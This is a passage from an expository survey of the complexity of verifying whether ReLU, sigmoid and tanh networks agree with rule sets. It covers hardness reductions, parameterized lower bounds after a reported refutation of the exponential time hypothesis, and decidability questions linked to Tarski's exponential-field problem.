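for a small constant ε. They claimed that, for x between 0 and 1, the filter's value lies between 0 and ε only if x is within ε of 0 or of 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that this is false: the value lies in that range for every x between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, for example, it is 0. They replaced the filter with

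ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which equals |x − 1/2| − 1/2 and is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. The network now has to satisfy the extra condition that this value is 0 for every input. Katz and colleagues fixed the same problem in a different way in their extended version. Wurm's network needs no filter, because a variable at 0.5 makes neither its own literal nor the negation positive.

### Other rules, simpler networks

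The rule "always output 0" is a decision tree with a single leaf, so the proof applies to any rule language that can express a constant output. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that the proof also extends to almost any fixed target function, by adding the hard network to a network that computes the target. The sum equals the target exactly when the hard network is 0 everywhere. For example, adding the clamp network to N gives a network that agrees with "if x1 ≥ x2, output x1; else output x2" on the unit square exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The check is therefore still hard in general when the target function is known in advance.

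One might hope that the problem becomes easy for simpler networks. Sälzer and Lange show that reachability remains NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. They use the network

N(x) = |x_1 − 1/2| + … + |x_n − 1/2| − p_1(x) − … − p_m(x),

where each absolute value takes two ReLU units. For each clause j, the penalty p_j(x) is ReLU(1 − s_j), where s_j adds up x_i for each variable in the clause and 1 − x_i for each negated variable.

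On the cube, each absolute value is at most 1/2 and reaches 1/2 only if x_i is 0 or 1. The penalties are never negative, so the output can reach n/2 only at an input of 0s and 1s with no penalty, which is a satisfying assignment. If the network accepts when its output is at least n/2, it agrees with the rule "always reject" exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. For the three-clause formula above, the output at (1, 1) is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, which is n/2. The fourth clause adds a penalty of 1 there and lowers the output to 0.

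This hardness result is about labels. Deciding whether a network's output is exactly 0 everywhere is easy with one hidden layer, so the type of agreement can matter for very shallow networks.

Restricting the weights does not, in general, make the problem easier either. Sälzer and Lange prove that, for any positive rational numbers c and d, reachability is NP-hard for networks whose weights and biases all come from the set {−c, 0, d}. If c = d and the constraints may be arbitrary linear inequalities, the problem remains NP-hard without the value 0. It is also hard for pure ReLU networks in which no unit has more than two inputs with nonzero weight.

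### A tolerance does not help

Deciding agreement remains coNP-complete even if the network may differ from the rule by up to a tolerance ε. In this it is unlike some hard optimisation problems, for which finding an answer close to the best one is much easier than finding the best one.

Allowing a tolerance doesn't make the problem easier, as the clamp network shows. Its largest output is 0 if the formula is unsatisfiable and 1 if it is satisfiable. For any ε up to 1, the network therefore stays within ε of the rule "always output 0" (meaning that the gap is smaller than ε) exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The same argument works for a tolerance of 1,000 if we multiply the output by 1,000, which adds only a few digits to the description of the network. A tolerance helps on this family only if it exceeds the range of the network's outputs, and then the network counts as agreeing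 with the rule whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* gives a more general proof, for two networks. It starts from any reachability problem, consisting of a network M and linear constraints on its input and output. The first network in the comparison is M itself. The second outputs M(x) + d(x), where d(x) measures whether x meets the constraints. It works as follows for a tolerance ε:

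1. Write each constraint as "expression ≤ b" and compute max(0, expression − b + ε). The result is larger than ε exactly when x violates the constraint.
2. Take the largest of these numbers, v(x), using a pyramid of ReLU units that each help to compare two numbers.
3. Set d(x) = max(0, 2ε − v(x)).

If x meets all the constraints, v(x) is at most ε and d(x) is at least ε. Otherwise, v(x) exceeds ε and d(x) is less than ε. The two networks' outputs differ by d(x), so they differ by at least ε on some input exactly when the reachability problem has a solution. Since M cancels out, one could equally compare a network that computes d with the rule "always output 0".

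Adding a tolerance changes only the disagreement condition and still leaves a linear program, so membership in coNP is as simple to prove as it is without one. Agreement within a tolerance is therefore coNP-complete.

### Equal labels

In 2024, Teuber and colleagues proved that deciding whether two networks have equal labels is also coNP-complete, which had been unclear until then.

Teuber and colleagues needed a different proof for equal labels than for tolerances. With a tolerance, a gap of exactly ε already counts as a violation, so the constraints of the reachability problem can include equality. Equal labels are violated only if some other output is strictly larger. They therefore first proved that reachability is NP-complete even if all constraints are strict inequalities. Then they built two networks with two outputs each. The first network outputs u + 1 and u − 1 for some number u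 that depends on the input, so it always assigns the first label. The second network outputs e and −e, where e is the largest value of "left side minus right side" among the constraints. It assigns the second label exactly when e is negative, which means that the input satisfies every strict constraint.

The clamp network gives a shorter proof of hardness for labels. Let one network always output (1/2, 0), and let the other output 1/2 and the value of the clamp network. The first network always assigns label 1. The second does the same if the formula is unsatisfiable, but at any satisfying assignment its second output is 1, which exceeds 1/2, so the label changes regardless of how ties are broken. Since the first network is equivalent to the rule "always label 1", the argument also covers comparing a network with a rule set.

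### Estimating the largest gap

Instead of fixing a tolerance, one could try to approximate the largest gap between the outputs of the network and the rule set. If the rule set always outputs 0 and the network's output is never negative, this gap is the network's maximum output. Froese and colleagues explain why approximating a network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, a result they credit to earlier work by Froese and others.

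Suppose an algorithm always returned an estimate within a factor of 1,000 of the true maximum. Its estimate would be 0 when the maximum is 0 and at least 0.001 when the maximum is 1, so running it on the clamp network would show whether the formula is satisfiable. The same argument works for any other factor. Therefore, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the maximum to within a fixed factor for all networks.

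An algorithm can still quickly compute an upper bound on the gap that is correct but possibly far too high. If that bound is below ε, it proves agreement within ε. But unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee for every network that its bound is close to the true gap.

### Random noise in the weights

The networks in these proofs have neat weights, such as 1, −1 and 2. Perhaps the difficulty depends on exact coincidences between weights, and a little random noise would remove it. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programs can be very slow on specially designed inputs, but it is fast on average once random noise is added to them. Smoothed analysis is the study of worst-case inputs after a small random disturbance.

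Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, tests this idea in a setting where an adversary picks a network and every weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise. The algorithm must decide whether the noisy network's output stays at or below a given threshold on the whole cube. Soltanalian proves that no algorithm that is always correct runs in expected polynomial time for every network the adversary could pick, even if the noise has a fixed standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005. The proof assumes that randomised algorithms cannot solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time with a small probability of error, a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer, at most three inputs per hidden unit, and original weights between −1 and 1.

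The clamp network would not be enough to prove this. Its maximum is either 0 or 1 however large the formula is, but the combined effect of the noise grows with the number of weights and can exceed 1. Soltanalian therefore uses a network in which the difference grows too. Each clause has four ReLU units. Three of them together add 1/3 for every true literal, and the fourth subtracts 1/3 for every true literal after the first, so a true clause contributes 1/3 and a false one contributes 0. As with the clamp network, rounding an input to 0s and 1s never lowers the output, so the maximum is one third of the largest number of clauses that any assignment can satisfy.

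A theorem by Johan Håstad provides the large difference. It is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment makes at least a tenth of the clauses false, even when every formula is guaranteed to be one of these two kinds. With m clauses, the network's maximum is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second, so a threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of m/60, or about 0.017m, on each side. Soltanalian bounds how much the noise can move the output anywhere on the cube. This bound also grows in proportion to m, but its average is below 0.009m. The probability that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is less than 0.04 percent for 64 clauses.

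A numerical experiment illustrates why the margin has to grow. Soltanalian joined up to 128 small networks into one and measured the noise level at which the bound still guaranteed the right answer in half of the trials. This level stayed at about 0.0011 when every small network contributed to the margin, but fell from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085 when only one did.

The question becomes harder still if, instead of adding random noise to the weights once, we ask whether any choice of weights within small intervals would make the network violate a property. Wurm shows in the 2026 paper that this is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even for networks with no ReLU units. It is this hard because an unknown weight multiplies an unknown activation, so the constraints are no longer linear.

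### What the proofs imply about a trained network

All of these theorems are about the worst case, so they do not imply that any particular trained network is hard to check. The hard families in the proofs consist of networks built to encode formulas, and nobody has shown that training on data tends to produce such networks.

Sälzer and Lange correctly argue that practical networks easily meet the conditions for hardness, since one hidden layer and three weight values are enough. Shallow depth or simple weights therefore do not guarantee that an algorithm will be fast on all such networks, but a particular network can meet the conditions for hardness and still be easy to check. Soltanalian is similarly cautious about the result on noise, which leaves open whether typical trained networks are hard to check. That result also allows for fast algorithms on networks with special structure, such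 as those with few unstable units (ReLU units that computed bounds cannot show to be always on or always off).

Agreement is much easier to check when the network is monotone. If all its weights are non-negative, raising an input can never lower the output, so the output on a box is highest at the corner where all inputs are largest and lowest at the opposite corner. Each leaf of a decision tree that tests one input at a time describes a box, so running the network twice per leaf gives the exact range of its outputs there. Checking whether such a tree matches the network within a tolerance then takes very little computation, even with millions of hidden units.

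However, the designer has to build this structure in or know some other way that it is there. Wurm proves, with a small extension of the clamp network, that deciding whether an arbitrary ReLU network is monotone is itself coNP-complete. For a trained network without such a guarantee, we can't predict from the theorems whether a solver will succeed, and the practical way to find out is to run one.

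## How depth and the number of inputs change the difficulty

In the hardness proofs, formulas with more variables produce networks with more inputs, and those with more clauses produce networks with more hidden units. Many networks that people want to check are small in at least one respect, such as a controller with only two or three inputs or a simple classifier with a single hidden layer. Whether this makes agreement easier to decide depends on what is small and on which kind of agreement is required.

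Some papers count only hidden layers when measuring depth, while others also count the output layer, so an "ℓ-layer" network has ℓ − 1 hidden layers. Depth here means the number of hidden layers, except in formulas that contain ℓ.

### Exact equality with one hidden layer

Stargalla and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether two networks with one hidden layer each compute exactly the same function. The algorithm places the networks side by side and subtracts one output from the other. This gives a single network with one hidden layer, and the algorithm checks whether that network outputs 0 everywhere.

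A unit ReLU(w·x + b) is linear on each side of the set where w·x + b = 0, and its graph bends at that set. The set is a point for one input, a line for two, and a hyperplane in general. Units with different hyperplanes cannot cancel each other's bends, because most points on one hyperplane lie on none of the others. The algorithm can therefore group the units by hyperplane and examine each group separately.

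Within a group, every unit computes ReLU(c_i g(x)) for the same linear function g and some nonzero number c_i. Let a_i be the weight that the output layer gives to the unit. Where g is positive, only the units with positive c_i are on, and where g is negative, only the others are. The bends cancel exactly when

sum of a_i c_i over units with c_i > 0 = sum of a_i c_i over units with c_i < 0.

If some group fails this test, the network is nonzero on some input. If all groups pass, the network computes one linear formula plus a constant, and evaluating it at d + 1 suitably chosen points shows whether it is always 0. This last step is necessary because a network such as ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1) passes the test, since both sums are 1, but computes x1 − x2.

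The same idea works for a decision tree with a linear formula at each leaf. A unit's bend matters at a leaf only if its hyperplane passes through the interior of the leaf's region, which a linear program can check. Otherwise the unit is always on or always off in that region. A polynomial-time algorithm can therefore decide whether such a tree exactly equals a network with one hidden layer. For the small network N(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) and its correct rule, the bends lie along x1 = x2 and x2 = 0. Neither line passes through the interior of a leaf's region, so comparing one formula per leaf is enough.

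### Thresholds are hard even with one hidden layer

Deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever outputs a positive number is NP-complete, even for networks without biases. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved this in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*.

They reduce from a problem about graphs. Each edge of a graph has a positive or negative whole number as its weight, and one wants to split the nodes into two groups so that the weights of the edges between the groups add up to more than 0. The network has one input x_i for each node i and computes

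f(x) = sum of w_ij |x_i − x_j| over all edges {i, j},

where w_ij is the weight of the edge and each absolute value takes two ReLU units. If the inputs are 1 for the nodes in one group and 0 for the others, the output is the total weight between the groups.

Other inputs can produce a positive output only if a good split exists. For any input x and number t, the nodes split into those with x_i > t and the rest. The values of t that separate node i from node j form an interval of length |x_i − x_j|, so f(x) is the integral over t of the total weight of the split at t. If f(x) is positive, at least one split has positive total weight.

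For example, take three nodes a, b and c, with weight 2 on the edge ab, −1 on bc and −3 on ac. Separating b from the other two gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the network outputs 1 at the input (0, 1, 0). If we change the weight of bc to −3, the three possible splits have totals −1, −1 and −6, and the output is never positive. Testing whether either network is 0 everywhere takes no search, because each edge has its own hyperplane x_i = x_j, so the network is 0 everywhere only if every weight is 0. Testing whether the output is ever positive requires finding a split with a positive total among 2^(n−1) − 1 candidates, where n is the number of nodes.

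Checking equality is easier than checking an inequality here because equality requires the bends to cancel on each hyperplane separately. Whether the output exceeds a threshold at some input depends on all the units at once.

The graph construction works on any domain that contains a ball, however small, while Sälzer and Lange's earlier proof for one hidden layer relied on inputs between 0 and 1. Without biases, multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so if the output is positive anywhere, it is positive at inputs arbitrarily close to the origin. Biases can then move the origin to any point in the domain, and an output bias can set any threshold.

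Allowing a tolerance also makes the question hard for these shallow networks. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the output of Sälzer and Lange's network on the cube lies between −m and n/2, and it reaches n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The network therefore always differs from the rule "always output −m" by less than n/2 + m exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Of the three meanings of agreement, only exact equality becomes easy with one hidden layer.

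### Two hidden layers

Deciding exact equality is coNP-complete for networks with two hidden layers. One reason is that if f is a network with one hidden layer, then ReLU(f(x)) has two, and it is 0 everywhere exactly when f is never positive. Testing whether ReLU(f(x)) equals 0 on all inputs therefore answers the threshold question for f.

Stargalla and colleagues point this out but also give a direct reduction from satisfiability. The clamp network of the previous section has three hidden layers, and theirs makes do with two. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, it computes

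ReLU(ε − D(x) − P(x)), with ε = 1/(n + 1).

Here D(x) is the sum of the distances from each input x_i to the nearer of 0 and 1. P(x) is the sum of the clause penalties ReLU(1 − s_j) from Sälzer and Lange's network, where s_j is the sum of the literal values in clause j.

At a satisfying assignment, D and P are both 0 and the output is ε. To see that the output is 0 everywhere if the formula is unsatisfiable, consider two cases:

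- If some input is at least ε away from both 0 and 1, then D(x) ≥ ε and the output is 0.
- If every input is within ε of 0 or 1, rounding gives an assignment that makes some clause false. Each of its literals, at most n of them, adds at most ε to s_j, so the penalty is at least 1 − nε = ε and the output is 0.

For the unsatisfiable four-clause formula from the worked example, ε is 1/3. At the problematic input (0.5, 0.5), D is 1, so the output is 0. The network has 4n + m units in its first hidden layer and one in its second. Extra layers can pass the result along unchanged because z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), so deciding exact equality is coNP-complete for every fixed number of hidden layers of two or more. An earlier reduction (Wang, 2022) needed a depth that grew with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

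### An easy case with two hidden layers

Some pairs of networks with two hidden layers can still be tested for exact equality in polynomial time. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) gives a test that works when the two networks have the same layer sizes, the first hidden layer has no more units than there are inputs (a "bottleneck"), and the weights are generic. Generic weights produce no coincidences, such as bends that line up. An arbitrarily small change to the weights can make any network generic.

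Under these conditions, the outputs of the first hidden layer can take every combination of non-negative values, so the rest of the network behaves like a network with one hidden layer that receives those values as inputs. The bends in the function that such a network computes largely determine the network.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues list all the ways two generic sets of weights can give the same function. Reordering the units in a layer never changes the function, nor does multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. Some networks allow other changes too. For example, ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1) and ReLU(ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.5) both equal ReLU(x − 1). The first unit bends at 0 in one network and at 0.5 in the other, but neither bend affects the output because the second unit outputs zero there. An algorithm can check in polynomial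 time whether two sets of weights are related in one of the listed ways. With ten units in each hidden layer and at least ten inputs, reordering and rescaling are the only ways to keep the same function for at least 99 percent of weight settings, measured by volume.

This is consistent with the coNP-completeness result, because Stargalla and colleagues' network has more than four first-layer units per input, and many of its bends are parallel. The test also usually wouldn't apply to a rule set rewritten as a network, because such a network would usually contain repeated thresholds and aligned bends, which generic weights exclude. Gegenfurtner and colleagues expect that wider first layers could greatly increase the number of cases. For deeper networks, they show that examining consecutive pairs of layers does not reveal every way to change the weights without changing the function.

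### Few inputs mean few regions

If a network with n hidden units has few inputs, most of its 2^n conceivable activation patterns never occur. With one hidden layer, the n hyperplanes cut the input space into regions. Let r(n, d) be the largest possible number of regions for n hyperplanes and d inputs. The first n − 1 hyperplanes produce at most r(n − 1, d) regions. They also cut the last hyperplane, which has one dimension fewer, into at most r(n − 1, d − 1) pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. Therefore

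r(n, d) = r(n − 1, d) + r(n − 1, d − 1).

Without hyperplanes there is one region, so r(0, d) = 1, and with d = 0 the whole space is a point, so r(n, 0) = 1. The solution is

r(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of n things. Three lines in the plane, for instance, produce at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions, one fewer than the 8 conceivable patterns.

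| Inputs (d) | Most regions with 100 hidden units | Most regions with 200 hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 | 20,101 |
| 3 | 166,751 | 1,333,501 |
| 5 | 79,375,496 | 2,601,668,491 |
| 10 | about 19 trillion | about 24 quadrillion |

For a fixed number of inputs d, the number of regions grows only like n^d, where n is the number of hidden units. If there are at least as many inputs as hidden units, the formula gives 2^n, which is about 10^30 for n = 100, and the bound is of no use.

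Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, use this count to bound the running time of an algorithm that tests whether the output of a network with one hidden layer satisfies given linear constraints. The algorithm visits every region of the network and solves a few linear programs in each. For a fixed number of inputs d, the running time with n hidden units is at most proportional to n^(d+2) times the time needed to solve one linear program, so it is polynomial in n. Comparing the network with a decision tree only requires repeating the algorithm for each leaf.

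Ferlez and Shoukry prove a similar bound for "two-level lattice" networks, which compute the largest of several minimums of linear functions. The network N on the unit square is a simple example, since it outputs the larger of x1 and x2. In the bound, the number of linear functions is raised to the power 2d + 3, again not counting the time to solve the linear programs. These networks have more than one hidden layer and can represent any continuous piecewise linear function, but Ferlez and Shoukry point out that converting a deep network to this form before checking it can make it exponentially larger.

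For networks of any depth, Froese and colleagues describe the corresponding enumeration in their 2026 paper. The first hidden layer cuts the input space into at most about n^d regions, where n is now the largest number of units in a layer. Within each region, the weighted sums in the second hidden layer are linear functions of the input, so its units cut the region along at most n hyperplanes, again into at most about n^d pieces. Every further hidden layer multiplies the bound by n^d. For a network with ℓ layers, including the output layer, the total time is

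n^((ℓ−1)d) · poly(L),

where poly(L) is a polynomial in the length L of the network's description. With 100 units per layer and two inputs, the bound on the number of regions is 5,051 for one hidden layer, about 25.5 million for two and about 129 billion for three. If both the depth and the number of inputs are fixed, the running time is polynomial in the size of the network, for all three meanings of agreement. But the exponent is the product of the two.

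### Could the exponent stay fixed?

A running time like n^d is polynomial for each fixed d, but it becomes impractical as d grows. With 1,000 units and ten inputs, n^d is 10^30 steps, while an algorithm that took 2^d · n^2 steps would need about a billion. Theorists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm solves it in time f(d) · L^c, where f can be any computable function but the exponent c must not depend on d.

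A 2024 result gave some reason to hope for such an algorithm. Froese and colleagues studied whether a single ReLU layer always maps different inputs to different outputs. This problem is coNP-complete in general, but they found an algorithm that runs in (d + 1)^d times polynomial time, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d. They left open whether the threshold question is also fixed-parameter tractable.

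In 2026, Froese and colleagues showed that it almost certainly is not. Their proof starts from the Clique problem, which asks whether a graph contains k nodes that are all connected to each other. In a graph with n nodes, trying every set of k nodes takes about n^k steps. The standard assumption in this field, written FPT ≠ W[1], is that Clique has no fixed-parameter algorithm in k. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP. A problem is W[1]-hard if a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would give one for Clique.

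The reductions from 3-SAT don't help here, because they use one input per variable and so need many inputs. Froese and colleagues need a network with only about k inputs, however large the graph is. They use a version of Clique in which every node has one of k colours and the clique must contain one node of each colour. The construction works as follows:

1. Give every node a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 21 has this property.
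2. Use one input for each colour. For each input, add a function that is 0 except for narrow spikes of height 1 at the numbers of the nodes of that colour.
3. For each pair of colours, add a function of the sum of their two inputs. It has a spike of height 1 at each sum that belongs to an edge.

Suppose there are three colours, and the red nodes have the numbers 1 and 2, the green ones 4 and 8, and the blue ones 13 and 21. If the red and green inputs add up to 10, they must stand for red node 2 and green node 8, and there is a spike at 10 only if an edge connects these nodes. The three inputs and three pairs of inputs give six terms, so the network's maximum is 6 if there is a clique with one node of each colour. Otherwise, at every input at least one term is 0, so the maximum is at most 5.

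Each spike takes three ReLU units, all in the same hidden layer, so deciding whether the output of a network with one hidden layer ever exceeds a threshold is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. If we subtract 5 from the output in the example and apply one more ReLU, we get a network with two hidden layers that outputs 0 everywhere exactly when there is no such clique. A fixed-parameter algorithm for deciding exact equality with two hidden layers would therefore also imply FPT = W[1].

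The classes W[2], W[3] and so on lie above W[1], and their hardest problems are probably even further from being fixed-parameter tractable. Each level corresponds to logical circuits with more layers of large "and" and "or" gates than the level below. Each additional hidden layer lets a network evaluate one more layer of gates, and Froese and colleagues use this to prove that the threshold question for ℓ-layer networks is W[ℓ−1]-hard in d. They prove the same for estimating a network's maximum within any constant factor.

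The problem remains hard even with very few inputs if the network can be arbitrarily deep. The function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it ten times in a row takes only 20 hidden units but produces a zigzag with 1,024 linear pieces. Froese and colleagues prove that the threshold question is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, if the number of layers is not limited.

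### The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis

Froese and colleagues also state, in the September 2026 version of their paper, that enumerating regions is essentially optimal. They prove that no algorithm decides the threshold question in time f(d) · L^(o(d)), where the exponent o(d) grows more slowly than d. The proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, under which 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some c > 0.

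The refutation came a month later. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that OpenAI released its algorithm together with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that Anthropic followed with its own paper. For formulas with n variables, m clauses and a fixed maximum number of literals per clause, OpenAI's algorithm takes time

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)),

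where O(…) hides constant factors. It even counts the satisfying assignments. (The Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound.) The exponent is n divided by a quantity that grows without limit, so for every c > 0 the running time eventually drops below 2^(cn).

That quantity grows extremely slowly. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) calculates how large a formula must be before the bound beats trying all 2^n assignments. If the constant hidden in the exponent is 2, the formula needs about 10^32 variables, and if it is 3, about 10^126, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The paper also derives explicit constants from one of OpenAI's proofs. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the running time guaranteed by this proof is below 2^n only if the number of variables and clauses, written in binary, has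 more than a billion digits. The algorithm might run faster than that, but the proof doesn't guarantee a gain on any formula that could be written down.

The refutation does not provide a faster way to check networks either. The reductions described so far translate formulas into networks, so they would turn a fast network checker into a fast SAT algorithm, but not the reverse. Networks can also be translated into formulas, because the problem is in coNP, but the translation may need so many extra variables that the new algorithm's speedup disappears. Fortnow explains that this happens with the travelling salesman problem.

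Like the coNP-completeness results, the W-hardness results still stand. The exponential time hypothesis implies FPT ≠ W[1], but FPT ≠ W[1] can be true without it, and nobody has found a fixed-parameter algorithm for Clique. The more precise lower bounds on running times may still be true, but their proofs assume the exponential time hypothesis, which has turned out to be false.

### Which lower bounds can be recovered

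Within days of the refutation, complexity theorists began to rebuild such bounds on other assumptions, and their results can be applied to networks.

Stargalla and colleagues showed that, under the exponential time hypothesis, no algorithm can decide in time 2^(o(d)) whether a network with two or more hidden layers has more than one linear region. Their construction gives the same bound for exact equality. A slightly weaker version of the bound follows from FPT ≠ W[1]. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) lists a lower bound for satisfiability with clauses of any length, a case that the new algorithms do not cover. If FPT ≠ W[1], no algorithm solves this problem in time 2^(o(n)) times a polynomial in the formula's length. This bound applies only to running times for which one can compute how large n must be for the exponent to fall below any given fraction of n.

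This bound holds because a formula can describe a clique with few variables. Naming one of a million nodes takes 20 bits, so 200 true/false variables can name ten nodes. Adding one clause for each forbidden combination rules out pairs that are not connected. Stargalla and colleagues' network can encode clauses of any length and has one input per variable. Together, the two results imply that, under FPT ≠ W[1] and with the same proviso, no algorithm can decide exact equality with two hidden layers in time 2^(o(d)) times a polynomial in the network's size.

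A lower bound in terms of the network's total length L can be recovered from an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. The hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−δ)) for any fixed δ > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with this, because their exponent is still larger than n^0.99 for large n. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proves a general theorem that uses the hypothesis to convert reductions from 3-SAT into lower bounds. In Stargalla and colleagues' reduction, the network's length is at most proportional to the square of the number of variables and clauses, so the theorem excludes a running time of 2^(L^(1/2−δ)) for every fixed δ > 0. This is nearly as strong as the old bound, which excluded 2^(o(√L)).

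The claim that enumeration is essentially optimal needs a stronger assumption than FPT ≠ W[1], which rules out a fixed exponent but would still allow an algorithm that solves the threshold question in time L^√d, much faster than L^d. Molter describes a proposal by Stefan Szeider to use a particular clique problem as the basis for the lower bound. The problem asks whether a graph whose nodes form a k × k grid has a clique with one node from each row. Trying all k^k choices takes time 2^O(k log k), and Szeider's hypothesis is that no algorithm takes only 2^(o(k log k)). Molter reports that this implies the old lower bound for Clique, which excludes time f(k) · n^(o(k)). Froese and colleagues' reduction then extends the bound to networks, so under Szeider's hypothesis the exponent in d is again the best possible up to a constant factor. The known SAT algorithms do not refute this hypothesis,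 but it is new, and researchers have had only weeks to try to refute it.

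## Other activations, finite-precision arithmetic and recurrent networks

All the results so far concern feedforward ReLU networks that compute with exact numbers. Each unit in such a network has two states and is linear in each, so every disagreement with a rule set has a short certificate. Other activation functions, rounded arithmetic and feedback loops each remove part of that structure.

### Sigmoid and tanh units

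The sigmoid function, σ(x) = e^x / (e^x + 1), rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. A network built only from such units is analytic, so if it follows one linear formula on any small patch of a connected domain, it follows that formula on the whole domain. It therefore cannot exactly equal the small network N on the unit square, because N outputs x1 on one side of the diagonal and x2 on the other. Claims that a smooth network matches a rule set almost always concern labels or allow a tolerance.

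For labels, nobody knows whether the problem is decidable, meaning that some algorithm answers every instance correctly after finitely many steps. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) linked the decidability of such questions to a problem that the logician Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. Tarski had found an algorithm that decides whether any statement about real numbers is true, if the statement is built from addition, multiplication, comparison, the logical connectives, "for all" and "there is". He asked whether such an algorithm exists when statements may also contain the exponential function.

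If it does, it also decides agreement for sigmoid and tanh networks. The search for a counterexample uses the same list of conditions as for ReLU networks, except that each sigmoid unit with input x and output y contributes the equation

(e^x + 1) · y = e^x.

The whole list is then a statement of the kind that Tarski asked about.

Isac and colleagues also prove a converse, but it needs networks that contain a less common unit as well, NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1). They show that an algorithm for networks with sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and NLReLU units would solve Tarski's problem. The proof builds up the missing operations one at a time:

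1. Logarithms: for x between 0 and 1, ln(x) = σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x). The last term is NLReLU(x), and the inverses are available because one can ask for an input a with σ(a) = x. At x = 1/2, the three terms are 0, −1.0986 and 0.4055, which add up to −0.6931, the logarithm of 1/2. For x above 1, NLReLU(x − 1) gives the logarithm directly.
2. Multiplication: for positive numbers, c = a · b exactly when ln(c) = ln(a) + ln(b). Negative numbers only require a case distinction.
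3. A bounded exponential: y = exp(1/(1 + x²)) exactly when ln(y) · (x² + 1) = 1.

The third function is enough because Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed that an algorithm for statements with this bounded function would also give one for statements with the full exponential.

For networks without NLReLU, only the first direction has been proved, so agreement for pure sigmoid and tanh networks could be decidable even if no algorithm exists for Tarski's problem. Isac and colleagues report that earlier work had already shown the case of a single hidden layer to be decidable.

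The problem is hard even when the specification is a single threshold. Isac and colleagues convert any combination of linear conditions on a network's outputs into the question of whether a slightly larger network ever outputs a number of at least 0. For example, −ReLU(−u) − ReLU(−v) is at least 0 exactly when both u and v are. A strict condition such as u < 0 becomes −u − ε ≥ 0, where ε is an additional input between 0 and 1. Comparing the larger network with the rule "always reject" is therefore as hard as checking the original conditions.

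### Whether Tarski's problem is still open

Tarski's problem still appears to be open as of December 2026. Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that the answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture holds for real numbers. The conjecture states that if n numbers are linearly independent over the rationals, so that none is a rational combination of the others, then at least n of these numbers and their exponentials satisfy no nontrivial polynomial equation with rational coefficients. Computing an expression to more digits can show that it differs from 0 but never that it equals 0. The conjecture limits the coincidences an algorithm has to consider when it checks whether an expression equals 0.

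*On the Elementary Theory of the Real Exponential Field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, March 2026) gives a new proof of decidability that still assumes Schanuel's conjecture. It shows that, if the conjecture holds, a short scheme of axioms is enough to prove or disprove every statement about the reals with exponentiation. The axioms describe an ordered field in which every definable bounded set has a least upper bound, with an exponential function that equals its own derivative. An algorithm can then list all proofs from these axioms until it finds one of the statement or of its negation. The axioms are true of the real numbers even if the conjecture is false, so any answer the search returns is correct. Without the conjecture, however, the search is not known to always end, and even with it there is no useful bound on the time.

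Later work has not changed this. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (September 2026) lists the decidability of the real exponential field as a conjecture, and *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (D'Aquino and Eterović, November 2026) still treats Schanuel's conjecture as an unproved assumption. AI systems solved many old problems in the autumn of 2026, but the logic section of the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of results by an internal OpenAI model, includes Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers and not Tarski's problem.

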